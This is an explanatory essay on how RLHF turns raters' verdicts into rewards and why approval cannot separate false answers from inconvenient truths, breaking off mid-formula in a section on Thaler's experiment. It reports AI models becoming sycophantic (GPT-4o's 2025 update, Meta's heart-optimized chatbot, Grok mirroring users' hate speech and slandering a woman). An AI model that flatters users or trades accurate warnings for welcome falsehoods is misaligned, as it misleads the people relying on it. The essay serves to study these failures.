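# Wrong or Inconvenient: Telling Apart the Reasons Raters Reject an AI's Answers

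## How raters' verdicts train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but little tendency to answer a question well. They then adjust it towards answers that people want, in a phase called post-training. Much of this phase relies on verdicts from raters, who read one or more answers and record which is best, or whether a single answer is good or bad. Raters may be paid contractors or ordinary users of a chatbot, and sometimes another model does the rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "preference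 selection" among the tasks that crowd workers do to improve its models.

A rater may reject an answer because it is false or because it is true but unwelcome. Training treats both rejections alike because of how it converts verdicts into numbers.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Much later work builds on the recipe behind InstructGPT, a model OpenAI released in 2022. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the next step uses these comparisons. Other developers show raters two answers side by side and ask how strongly they prefer one, on a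 scale of five or eight points. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these developers still usually reduce the response to a binary signal before training. The resulting data contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reason.

The step from comparisons to scores relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength *p* greater than zero, and sets the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B at *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)). Writing each strength as an exponential, *p* = e^*r*, and dividing top and bottom by the strength of A yields the form that developers apply to language models:

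P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *r*(A) is the reward of answer A, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A reward higher by 1 gives about 73%, and a reward higher by 3 gives about 95%.

The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, so the scale has no fixed point below which an answer is unacceptable, let alone false. Winning a comparison doesn't make an answer correct either, because raters pick the better of two answers and both may be wrong.

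One derivation of the formula, in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), assumes that the rater perceives each answer's reward plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the probability that the rater prefers A is exactly the logistic expression above. Anything that influences a rater must therefore be part of either the reward or the error. A passing distraction is part of the error, and its effect averages out over many comparisons. But a steady dislike of bad news shifts verdicts in a consistent direction, so it ends up in the reward, mixed with accuracy, clarity and whatever else raters consistently favour.

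Developers train a reward model on such verdicts to predict how much raters would approve of an answer. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score *r*. For each recorded comparison, training computes the loss −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same, 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. The procedure has changed little since InstructGPT. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) fitted a 72-billion-parameter reward model to human comparisons with this same objective, in one pass through the data, and described its score as a proxy for quality.

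A reward model matches raters about as well as raters match each other. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. This accuracy is desirable only to the extent that the raters' choices deserve copying.

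The single score also hides whether a judgment was contested, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. They add that RLHF assumes a verdict expresses a real preference, which they think is often untrue for questions of value. That objection concerns missing or unstable preferences, but a rater who dislikes a true answer may have a stable preference against it.

### From the reward model to the language model

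Raters play no direct part in the last stage. The language model generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The InstructGPT team ran this loop on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

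The divergence, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward model. In the exact solution, which practical algorithms approximate, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). Whether an answer is true affects this change in probability only where the reward model's scores happen to follow the truth.

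Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons in one step. Zeng and colleagues show that it follows from the same two formulas. It uses the same verdicts, so it doesn't change what they contain.

Users of a deployed chatbot seldom rank answers, but some press a button under a single one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, turned such reactions into a reward at Meta. They labelled each response 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not, and trained a classifier to predict the probability of a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages had one, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. They then trained a language model on this score along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the heaviest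 weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Models optimized too strongly for this score also learned to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward in training an April 2025 update of its model GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please the user even when that made its answers less accurate.

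### Where ground truth exists

Some answers can be checked without a rater. Ground truth is a record of which answers are correct that does not depend on the raters' verdicts. If a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a short script can extract its final number and compare it with 77. A proof checker can test whether a formal proof is valid, and unit tests can run a Fibonacci program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, who worked on the paper that coined the term, the team nearly called it "RL with Ground Truth rewards". They chose "verifiable" because a test can pass many different correct programs without anyone having written down a single right answer.

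The reward can be very simple. Zeng and colleagues describe a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in which an answer scored 2 points if it matched the known solution, −1.5 if it didn't, and −2 if it was missing or unreadable. Someone who dislikes an answer can't change that score.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that a check can be easy to run, exact and repeatable and still reward the wrong thing if it doesn't fit the question. One of its examples is a search task scored by the overlap between the model's words and a reference answer, where a model can earn partial credit for quoting the wrong passage.

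The larger limit is that programs can score only some tasks. Lambert's contrasting example is a request to explain opportunity cost, where a good response has to be clear, complete and helpful as well as accurate, and no script can determine whether it is. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) puts the vast majority of real-world tasks in this category. Among the customer prompts behind InstructGPT, about 18% were classification and question answering, while about 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming. Those 2022 figures cover one product, and the mix has surely changed since, but advice, planning and interpretation are still hard to score by program.

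Developers have begun to fill the gap with rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that a second language model checks one by one. Rubrics make judgments more orderly, but they don't supply ground truth, because the score still depends on the judging model's opinion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies strong dependence on that judge as a drawback of the method. Many developers therefore combine several sources of feedback. DeepSeek trained its R1 model first on checkable problems and later on preferences, partly to fix the poor prose that resulted from using checks alone.

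### A founder and her accounts

Sometimes there is no ready way to check a model's answer. For example, the founder of a small company gives a language model her accounts and asks how long the money will last. The company has $900,000 in the bank. Last month it spent $100,000 more than it took in, and $50,000 of that was listed as "equipment". The model answers that the company will run out of cash in nine months, and the founder gives the answer a thumbs-down.

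If the equipment was a single purchase, the model has misread it as a monthly cost. The true figure is eighteen months, not nine, and the founder rejects the answer because it is wrong. If the equipment is leased by the month, nine months is right. The founder half knows this, but she rejects the answer because she does not want to hear it.

The accounts, the answer and the thumbs-down are identical in both cases. Either way, a reward model trained on this record learns to give low scores to similar answers to similar prompts.

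The information needed to check the figure exists, but it is outside the record. Anyone with the lease contract could check the figure in a minute, and in nine months the bank balance will show whether it was right, too late to be useful. If the accounts had included the lease terms, someone could have recomputed the figure from the prompt alone. But a rater can give a thumbs-down without doing that calculation, and developers who collect millions of reactions don't do it for each one.

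A thumbs-down is usually taken to mean that the model made a mistake. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This is plausible as a statement about averages, and verdicts do carry information about truth. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and invented facts about half as often when asked to stick to a supplied text. But an average doesn't show whether a particular rater rejected an answer because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient. Han and colleagues at Meta met a related difficulty with a model that predicted users' heart reactions. It sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal even when it is right. Filtering the training data barely helped, and they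 left the correction to a separate safety reward, which had its own labels from expert annotators.

Replacing the founder with a neutral rater would remove the motive to reject a true answer, but also the knowledge needed to recognise a false one. A contractor has no stake in the company and no reason to resent the number nine, but doesn't know whether the equipment was bought or leased. Lambert reports that practitioners have not settled whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. He credits the question to John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper.

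The harm from a mistaken verdict follows from the training formula. Suppose the founder sees two answers, nine months and eighteen months, and picks eighteen. The starting model gives nine months with probability 80% and eighteen with 20%, and after many such verdicts the reward model scores eighteen higher by 2. With β at 1, the trained model gives eighteen months 65% of the time. With β at 0.5, it does so 93% of the time. Training has corrected an error if the equipment was a single purchase, but if it was a lease, the model has learned to give an answer that hides a coming bankruptcy.

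### Four cases, two of them harmful

An answer can be true or false, and it can also be welcome or inconvenient. An answer is inconvenient if the rater wishes it were untrue or unsaid, whatever the evidence. The table shows what happens when the founder bases her verdict only on her wishes.

| | Welcome: "eighteen months" | Inconvenient: "nine months" |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | She accepts a true answer. No harm. | **Harm: she rejects an inconvenient truth.** Training makes accurate warnings rarer. |
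| **False** | **Harm: she accepts a welcome falsehood.** Training makes false comfort more common. | She rejects a false answer. No harm, though her reason was a poor one. |

A rater who cared only about accuracy would agree with this founder in accepting welcome truths and rejecting inconvenient falsehoods. The two would disagree only in the harmful cases, where the founder rejects an inconvenient truth or accepts a welcome falsehood, and recognising those cases requires knowing whether the answer is true. The two harms also tend to occur together. When a rater compares nine months with eighteen and nine is right, choosing eighteen rejects the truth and accepts the falsehood in a single click.

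Without ground truth, approval alone cannot separate the rejection of a false answer from the rejection of an inconvenient truth, because the founder gives a thumbs-down in both cases. Another training signal could separate them only if it differed between the two cases while her accounts, the model's answer and her verdict stayed the same. Such a signal, if one exists, might come from raters who would welcome the bad news, from raters' predictions of one another's verdicts, from a verdict the founder gives before she knows which company the figures belong to, or from the internal state of the model that produced the answer.

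## What it means for an answer to be wrong, disbelieved or inconvenient

A rater can reject a true answer in good faith because it is improbable given what she knows. Suppose the founder's company leases its equipment, so nine months is the right figure, but the business partner who signed the contract told her they had bought it. She has no reason to doubt him. She reads "nine months", concludes that the model has mistaken a purchase for a monthly cost, and presses thumbs-down. She is wrong, but she isn't avoiding bad news, and she would change her rating if someone showed her the contract.

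The usual contrast between rejecting an answer because it is false and rejecting it because it is unwelcome leaves out the rater who rejects a true answer because she thinks it is false. Raters act on what they believe, so a sincere rejection shows at most that the rater believed the answer was false.

### Three separate properties

An answer is wrong if it is false, or if the available evidence does not support it. A rater disbelieves an answer if she honestly judges it to be false, whether or not it is. An answer is inconvenient to her if she wishes it were untrue or unsaid. Wrongness doesn't depend on the rater, while disbelief depends on her information and how she weighs it, and inconvenience depends on what she wants.

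These properties can occur in any combination. For example, an answer can be disbelieved without being wrong or inconvenient. This happens if the partner tells the founder that the equipment is leased when the company bought it. The answer "eighteen months" is correct and she would love to believe it, but she rejects it as too good to be true.

The definition of a wrong answer has two parts because whether an answer is true and whether the evidence supports it are separate questions. A model that guessed "nine months" without reading the accounts might be right by luck, and a careful forecast can turn out false. People need the ground truth to tell whether an answer is false. Until they have it, they can only assess how well the evidence supports the answer.

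Honest raters will reject some truths even if they reason perfectly. Suppose the founder trusts her partner enough to put the chance of a lease at 10%. If the model reads such entries correctly four times in five, it is four times as likely to answer "nine months" when there is a lease as when there isn't. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by that factor. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%. She should now think a lease more likely than before, but still judge the answer false. Out of a hundred founders who receive this answer in her position, about 31 will reject a true answer even though they care only about accuracy.

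The two kinds of rejection need different remedies. Better information will correct the founder who trusts her partner, but not the one who already half knows about the lease.

### Counterfactual tests

A click doesn't record the rater's reason, but different reasons imply different answers to the question of what would have changed the click.

In the certainty test, we ask whether a rater would still reject the answer if she were sure it was true. We ask about her verdict rather than her feelings because she can hate the news and still approve of the answer. If a founder would approve of the answer after seeing in the lease that it was true, she is rejecting it because she doesn't believe it, but if she would still reject it, she has some other objection.

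The certainty test misses motivated reasoning, which is judging evidence by whether it supports the conclusion one wants. A founder who badly wants eighteen months may persuade herself, on weak evidence, that the company bought the equipment. Proof that the company leased it would change her mind, so the test counts her as an honest disbeliever, even though she believed it was bought because she wanted to.

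To check whether a founder is applying a double standard, one can ask whether she would accept equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion. Suppose she dismisses "nine months" because a line that reads only "equipment" is ambiguous. If she accepts "eighteen months" without complaint when its only support is the same line, she is applying two standards. The comparison is fair only if both conclusions were equally likely given what she already knew. If her partner had told her about a purchase, for example, she would have a good reason to accept eighteen more readily than nine.

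A cleaner version, the stakes test, holds her information fixed and changes her interests. If she were negotiating to buy the company cheaply, she would hope for the shorter figure. Someone who is only weighing evidence would still reach the same verdict from the same accounts and the same remark from the partner. Raters can't change their interests at will, but some proposed rating methods approximate the test by changing the question instead. Combining the certainty test with the stakes test gives four diagnoses.

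| | Approves once sure the answer is true | Rejects it even when sure |
|---|---|---|
| **Same verdict with opposite stakes** | Honest disbelief | Another objection, such as rudeness |
| **Different verdict with opposite stakes** | Motivated disbelief | Open rejection of an inconvenient truth |

The table assumes that a rater has only one reason for rejecting an answer. A founder might have two, each sufficient on its own. She believes the company bought the equipment, and she would reject the bad news even if she knew it was true. Proving that the equipment was leased wouldn't change her verdict, because the answer would still be unwelcome. Making the lease good news for her wouldn't change it either, because she still wouldn't believe the answer. The table would therefore wrongly classify her reason as "another objection". Changing both conditions at once would reveal the mistake, because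 she would then approve the answer, while a rater who objected to its rudeness would still reject it.

Asking raters these questions directly would help only a little. The essayist Paul Graham observed in *What You Can't Say* (2004) that people who are bad at mathematics find out from their test results, while people who are bad at open-mindedness tend to think they are good at it. He also recalled a 1989 eye-tracking study of radiologists searching chest images for cancer. Even when they missed a lesion, their eyes had usually paused on it. The study suggests how someone could register a fact and sincerely deny having noticed it, although it concerned perception rather than wishes. A founder who half knows about the lease may therefore give an honest but incorrect account of her reasons.

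### Objections that have nothing to do with belief

Raters also reject answers for being rude, irrelevant, misleading or dangerous. A different change would remove each of these objections while leaving the facts as they are.

| Objection | Answer that prompts it | Change that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rudeness | "Nine months, as anyone who can add would see" | The same figure, put politely |
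| Irrelevance | An accurate explanation of how leases work | A question about leases |
| Misleading wording | "You still have $900,000 in the bank" | Adding how much the company loses each month |
| Danger | Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent | A reader who could do no harm with them |

Misleading wording is closest to falsehood. The founder would agree that the sentence about the bank balance is true, but as an answer to how long the money will last, it implies that she is safe. Her objection passes the certainty test when the test is applied to the sentence itself, but fails when it is applied to what the sentence implies. A fair assessment therefore has to consider what a reasonable reader would conclude, and an answer that leads such a reader to a false conclusion counts as wrong even if every word is accurate.

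Raters can use rudeness as a pretext for rejecting an answer they dislike. A founder who complains about the tone of "nine months" might object to any wording of it. Asking her to rate a polite version would show whether tone was the problem. Raters who are lenient about blunt remarks on a competitor's finances but strict about blunt remarks on their own are responding to more than tone.

Some answers make no claim that could be true or false, so users can reject them without disbelieving anything. Meta's model of user reactions, for example, gave low scores to proper refusals because the users behind those scores didn't get what they wanted.

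### Reasons to believe and reasons to click

Philosophers describe the difference between disbelief and inconvenience using two kinds of reason for a belief, often called evidential and practical. *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (Hieronymi, 2005) starts from the fact that a consideration can count in favour of a belief by showing either that it is true or that it would be good to have. A butler's desire for revenge is an evidential reason to believe that he committed a murder. Now suppose that a mob will kill a witness who doesn't testify convincingly against the butler, and that the witness is a terrible liar. Believing in the butler's guilt would save the witness's life, so the threat is a practical reason to believe it, but it is no evidence that he is guilty.

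The line is harder to draw than the example suggests. Earlier proposals separated reasons about what is believed from reasons about the state of believing it. Hieronymi replies that the same fact can be both, because evidence that a claim is true is usually also a reason to think it would be good to believe. She proposes that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. A witness who settles whether the butler did it has thereby formed a belief about his guilt, while a witness who settles only whether it would be good to believe him guilty has formed a belief about that belief, and may still think him innocent. Hieronymi calls considerations that bear on whether a claim is true "constitutive" reasons for believing it, and the rest "extrinsic".

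By this standard, the partner's remark, though false, gives the founder a constitutive reason to disbelieve "nine months". Her dread of telling the staff is an extrinsic reason. Hieronymi stresses that the distinction does not separate good reasons from bad ones. Disbelief can rest on the right kind of reason and still be mistaken, because a person can be wrong about a fact, about whether it bears on the question, or about whether it is enough to settle it.

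Her account also implies that a verdict reveals less than a belief would. She argues that the distinction doesn't apply to ordinary actions such as turning left or preparing dinner, because any reason for preparing dinner bears directly on whether to prepare it. Pressing a thumbs-down button is also an action, so although dread alone can't settle for the founder whether nine months is false, it is an ordinary reason to press the button. Guidelines to judge accuracy alone are meant to make the verdict match the rater's belief. Paid contractors have some incentive to follow them, but a chatbot's users can press the button for any reason.

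Philosophers disagree about whether practical reasons are the wrong kind of reason for belief. In 1877 the mathematician William Clifford told the story of a shipowner who stifled his doubts about an old ship, let it sail and collected the insurance when it sank. He concluded that it is wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* suggests that his considered view was milder. William James replied in 1896 that believing beyond the evidence is sometimes acceptable. Rinard (2018), in *Equal treatment for belief*, goes further and argues that the same principles govern what people should do and what they should believe. If they should choose the act with the highest expected value, they should also choose the belief with the highest expected value, where they have a choice. Founders who work better because they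 believe the eighteen-month figure would then have a reason to believe it.

Rinard's view concerns what a person should believe, so even if she is right, it doesn't make the answer of eighteen months true. She adds that evidence usually does give people a reason to believe, because true beliefs are so useful. A developer who wants a model to forecast bank balances needs raters to judge what the balance will be, not which belief would do the founder good.

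Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, distinguishes views like Rinard's from the subtler "pragmatic encroachment", which lets practical considerations matter without treating them as reasons for belief. In its common form, it holds that the stakes affect how much evidence is enough. For the founder, the stakes justify demanding more evidence for the comfortable answer, even though nine months would mean painful cuts. Suppose that cutting costs needlessly would lose the company $200,000, and that failing to cut when the money is about to run out would lose it $900,000. Planning for nine months is then cheaper on average if the chance that nine months is right exceeds 200/(200 + 900), or about 18%.

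### Hard cases

Some answers are both false and inconvenient. If the model makes an arithmetic error and answers "three months", the founder will be right to reject the figure, but she might have rejected any short figure. A developer who tests raters only on answers of this kind will therefore give full marks to people who reject all bad news. The test also needs answers that are true but inconvenient, or false but convenient.

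Value judgments are harder to classify, because the certainty test assumes there is something to be certain of. If the model advises the founder to dismiss a third of her staff, the advice combines a forecast that the cuts would keep the company in business for another year with an evaluation that this is worth the harm to the people dismissed. The tests apply to the forecast in the usual way. But philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation can be true or false, and no record would settle it. A founder who accepts the forecast and still rejects the advice may value loyalty above the company's survival, which isn't the same as rejecting an inconvenient truth. She might also dispute the forecast because she dislikes the evaluation, so it helps if raters judge the two separately.

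The definition of "inconvenient" covers hazardous information. A safety reviewer who rejects a correct recipe for a nerve agent would rather nobody said it, whatever the evidence. Calling the recipe inconvenient is right as long as the word isn't taken to mean "unfairly rejected". She rejects it because it could harm people, and would do so whatever she personally stood to gain or lose. A method that restored every truth that raters dislike would restore the recipe too. Developers therefore need to know why a rater objected as well as whether the answer is true, and they have to decide separately which objections should outweigh accuracy.

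### Truth as what inquirers would finally agree on

All of this assumes that truth is different from approval. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce seems to deny this. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he explained truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates would ultimately agree. A critic might argue that if truth is only agreement, then raters' approval can't be mistaken, and an answer that everyone rejects is wrong by definition.

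Peirce's own wording rules out that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* quotes passages from 1901 and 1908 in which he described truth as agreement with an "ideal limit towards which endless investigation would tend". He added that if truth consists in satisfaction, "it cannot be any actual satisfaction", only the satisfaction that people would find if they pursued the inquiry to its end. The founder's thumbs-down expresses an actual dissatisfaction, felt before anyone has looked at the contract.

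The three definitions still work in Peirce's terms. A false answer is one that inquirers would reject in the end, a disbelieved answer is one that the rater rejects now on the evidence she has, and an inconvenient answer is one that she dislikes. Peirce also contrasted inquiry with other ways of settling opinion, such as clinging to a belief by refusing to look at contrary evidence, as a founder does when she avoids reading the lease. Recruiting more raters like her would make the verdict more stable but no closer to what inquirers would conclude in the end, because none of them would be adding to the inquiry.

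### Whether anger is a sign of truth

If inconvenient truths provoke a distinctive reaction, developers could look for that reaction. Graham suggested something similar about public opinion. He pointed out that nobody gets in trouble for claiming that 2 + 2 is 5 or that people in Pittsburgh are ten feet tall, because such claims are harmless. People get angry at statements they worry others might believe, and he suspected they get angriest at those "they worry might be true". His main example is Galileo, whom the church punished for saying that the earth moves.

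He proposed a related test based on vocabulary. When people attack a statement as "divisive" or "heretical" instead of arguing that it is false, he advised readers to start asking whether it might be true. He thought the worst thing anyone can say about a statement is that it is false, so a critic who could show that wouldn't need another label. Applied to raters, the test would treat "offensive" as a weaker sign of error than "incorrect". This is partly reasonable, because a rater who writes "incorrect" has at least made a claim that someone can check. But a statement can be worse than merely false, and someone falsely accused of theft, for example, has good reason to call the accusation malicious as well.

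The same example counts against the suggestion about anger. A person falsely accused of theft is furious even though she knows the accusation is false, because she worries that others might believe it. Graham compares threatening truths with absurd falsehoods, but the falsehoods that could be mistaken for inconvenient truths are plausible and damaging, and they make people angry too.

By Bayes' rule, anger at an inconvenient claim is evidence that the claim is true only if true claims cause anger more often than false ones. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 inconvenient claims are true, and that people get angry at 60% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones. They are then angry at 180 true claims and 350 false ones. Of the claims that anger them, 34% are true, compared with 30% of all the claims, so an observer learns very little from the anger. If people instead get angry at 80% of the false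 claims, as they might when many of them are slanders, they are angry at 180 true claims and 560 false ones. Only 24% of the claims that anger them are then true, which makes anger mild evidence of falsehood.

These figures are invented, and the real rates would differ by subject. The result depends on how much more often true claims cause anger than false ones do. If 30% of claims are true, true claims would have to cause anger about 2.3 times as often as false ones before a claim that angers people was more likely true than not. If 60% of true claims caused anger, no more than about 26% of false ones could. Graham gives historical examples but no rates, and the examples are a biased sample because people remember Galileo better than the many who caused outrage and were wrong.

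Graham wanted to find questions worth reopening, and even a weak clue can help with that if someone then examines the claim. When a reader objected that a claim isn't true just because people can't say it, Graham replied that his essay already implied this. Training a model by rewarding it for causing anger would remove that examination. The model could produce offensive claims without limit, and most of the new ones would be false. Suppose only 5% of its claims were true, and 60% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones caused anger. A claim that caused anger would then have about a 6% chance of being true.

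### Grok in July 2025

A developer who treats offensiveness as a virtue can end up collecting falsehoods, as happened with the chatbot Grok. Grok answers questions on the social network X, and its developer, xAI, belongs to Elon Musk. In June 2025 Musk asked users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use in training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found numerous falsehoods in the replies, including claims that second-hand smoke exposure isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

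Early in July xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the new version included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". On July 8 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic stereotypes. It also accused a woman in a video of celebrating the deaths of children in that month's floods in Texas, but NPR found what appeared to be the same video posted online in 2021. When users objected, Grok replied with phrases such as "truth ain't always comfy". These replies presented the anger as a sign that Grok was right, but the people it had slandered were angry because its claims were false.

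An inconvenient answer had helped prompt the changes. Grok had written that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, which NPR describes as accurate. Musk rejected the answer as "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix the model. The technology news site The Decoder reported that when The New York Times repeated the question after the July update, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents. Whatever his reason for objecting, the revised model replaced a supported answer with one Musk was more likely to welcome.

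xAI's own explanation is more complicated than a simple excess of political incorrectness. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces its statement, which blames a code change that went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 and stayed in place for 16 hours. By xAI's account, the change inserted outdated instructions, and experiments traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. The company concluded that these lines had led Grok to reinforce users' existing leanings, including hate speech in the same thread. Musk likewise called it "too eager to please".

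According to that explanation, sycophancy contributed to the posts at least as much as defiance did. The posts outraged many readers, but they matched the tone of the users who had provoked them. A claim that offends one group can please another, so a model that its defenders consider brave may simply be agreeing with whoever is asking.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison noted that the line about offending people does not appear in xAI's published prompt history. Journalists had blamed the instruction about well-substantiated claims, which is not among xAI's three lines. The worst posts appeared within hours of the code change, which fits xAI's version, but the earlier instruction was also in force and may have contributed.

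xAI removed that instruction on July 8 and later restored it in a stricter form. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the revised prompt, which still encouraged politically incorrect claims but required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The stricter wording made evidence the condition for a claim, yet it relied on the model to assess its own evidence.

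## Experiments that separate inconvenience from disbelief

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people's wishes affect how they assess evidence. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed the death penalty and showed them two studies, one that appeared to show it deters crime and one that appeared to show it doesn't. Students on each side found the results and methods of the study that agreed with them more convincing. After reading both studies, each side reported moving further towards the view it already held.

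The finding that people rate evidence more highly when it agrees with their beliefs has held up better than the finding that mixed evidence makes their views more extreme. In four follow-up studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found a substantial skew in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that people sometimes become more extreme after examining mixed evidence, but not often. The skew in ratings matters more for training a model, because a rater's job is to judge answers. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that even scientists thought better of research reports that agreed with their beliefs.

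If people rate two different studies, one may have better methods. Later experimenters avoided this problem by describing a single study and reversing its result for some readers. For example, two groups might read about the same comparison of murder rates across states, but one group reads that the death penalty reduced murders and the other that it didn't. Because the methods are identical, they can't explain why people rate the study lower when they dislike its conclusion.

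That still doesn't show that dislike is the cause. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people what they believed a study would find before they read the report. When the result matched their belief, they rated the methods more highly and found the results more important and interesting. But they had been asked what they expected, which may not have been what they hoped for.

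### Why an honest reader would do the same

A reader who cares only about accuracy has good reason to doubt a study that contradicts what she believes. Suppose that 80% of studies are sound and report the truth, while the other 20% are flawed and equally likely to report either result. If a reader who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime learns that a study found deterrence, Bayes' rule implies that she should be 86% confident that the study is sound. A reader who gives deterrence a 20% chance should be 62% confident after seeing the same report.

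| Reader's belief that the penalty deters | Chance the study is sound if it finds deterrence | Chance the study is sound if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 62% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 62% | 86% |

None of these readers wants a particular result, but their ratings still reverse when the result does, as in the experiments. Asking people to judge the methods before they see the result would remove the difference in ratings for both honest and motivated readers, so it wouldn't help tell them apart.

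Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticize the whole approach in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. Experimenters who reverse a result mean to change only how much the reader likes it, but they also change other things that affect her reasoning, such as how well the result fits what she already believes. The same objection applies to experiments that attribute identical information to different political parties, because a reader may trust her own party's claims more either because she wants the party to be right or because she thinks it usually is.

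Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, use the term "observational equivalence problem" for the difficulty that different motives can produce the same belief. A climate sceptic might dismiss a scientific report and accept an article about a "great climate hoax" because he is protecting his opinion, or because he is trying to get the facts right and trusts the news outlet more than he trusts scientists. Anyone who wants to persuade him has to address his wish to protect his opinion in the first case, and meet or change his standard of credibility in the second.

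Even people who move away from the evidence may be reasoning honestly. Druckman and McGrath describe a listener who thinks a speaker is knowledgeable but has opposing interests. That listener can reasonably do the opposite of what the speaker advises. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, likewise argue that two groups can disagree more after reading the same evidence without bias.

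These critics show that the older experiments can't establish motivated reasoning, but they don't show that it is rare. Druckman and McGrath say there is little clear evidence either way. The reader's wishes may also have shaped her 80% belief years earlier, in which case she is now reasoning honestly from a biased starting point. To see whether a wish affects a particular judgment, an experimenter needs evidence that an honest reader would treat the same way whatever she believed before.

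### Thaler's experiment

The middle row of the table suggests how to find such evidence. Someone who thinks the two results equally likely learns nothing about a study's soundness from either one. The experiment in *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2022) is built on this principle.

In one of his questions, subjects read that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and guessed the rate for 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. Each subject gave the figure she thought equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of her belief. A computer then picked one of two sources at random, "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong. If she had guessed 50, she read a message from that source saying that the answer was greater than 50 or less than 50. She wasn't told which source it was,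 and she stated, in tenths, the probability that it was True News. More accurate guesses and assessments gave her a better chance of a $10 bonus, so a comforting but unjustified answer could cost her money.

An honest subject learns nothing about the source from this message. True News sends the message "greater" if the answer is above 50, and she has just indicated that this has a 50% chance. Fake News sends it if the answer is below 50, which she thinks is equally likely. Both sources are therefore equally likely to send her either message.

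Thaler's formula for a motivated subject adds one term to Bayes' rule. Write T for True News, F for Fake News, *x* for the message and *p* for the probability of True News before the message arrives. Then

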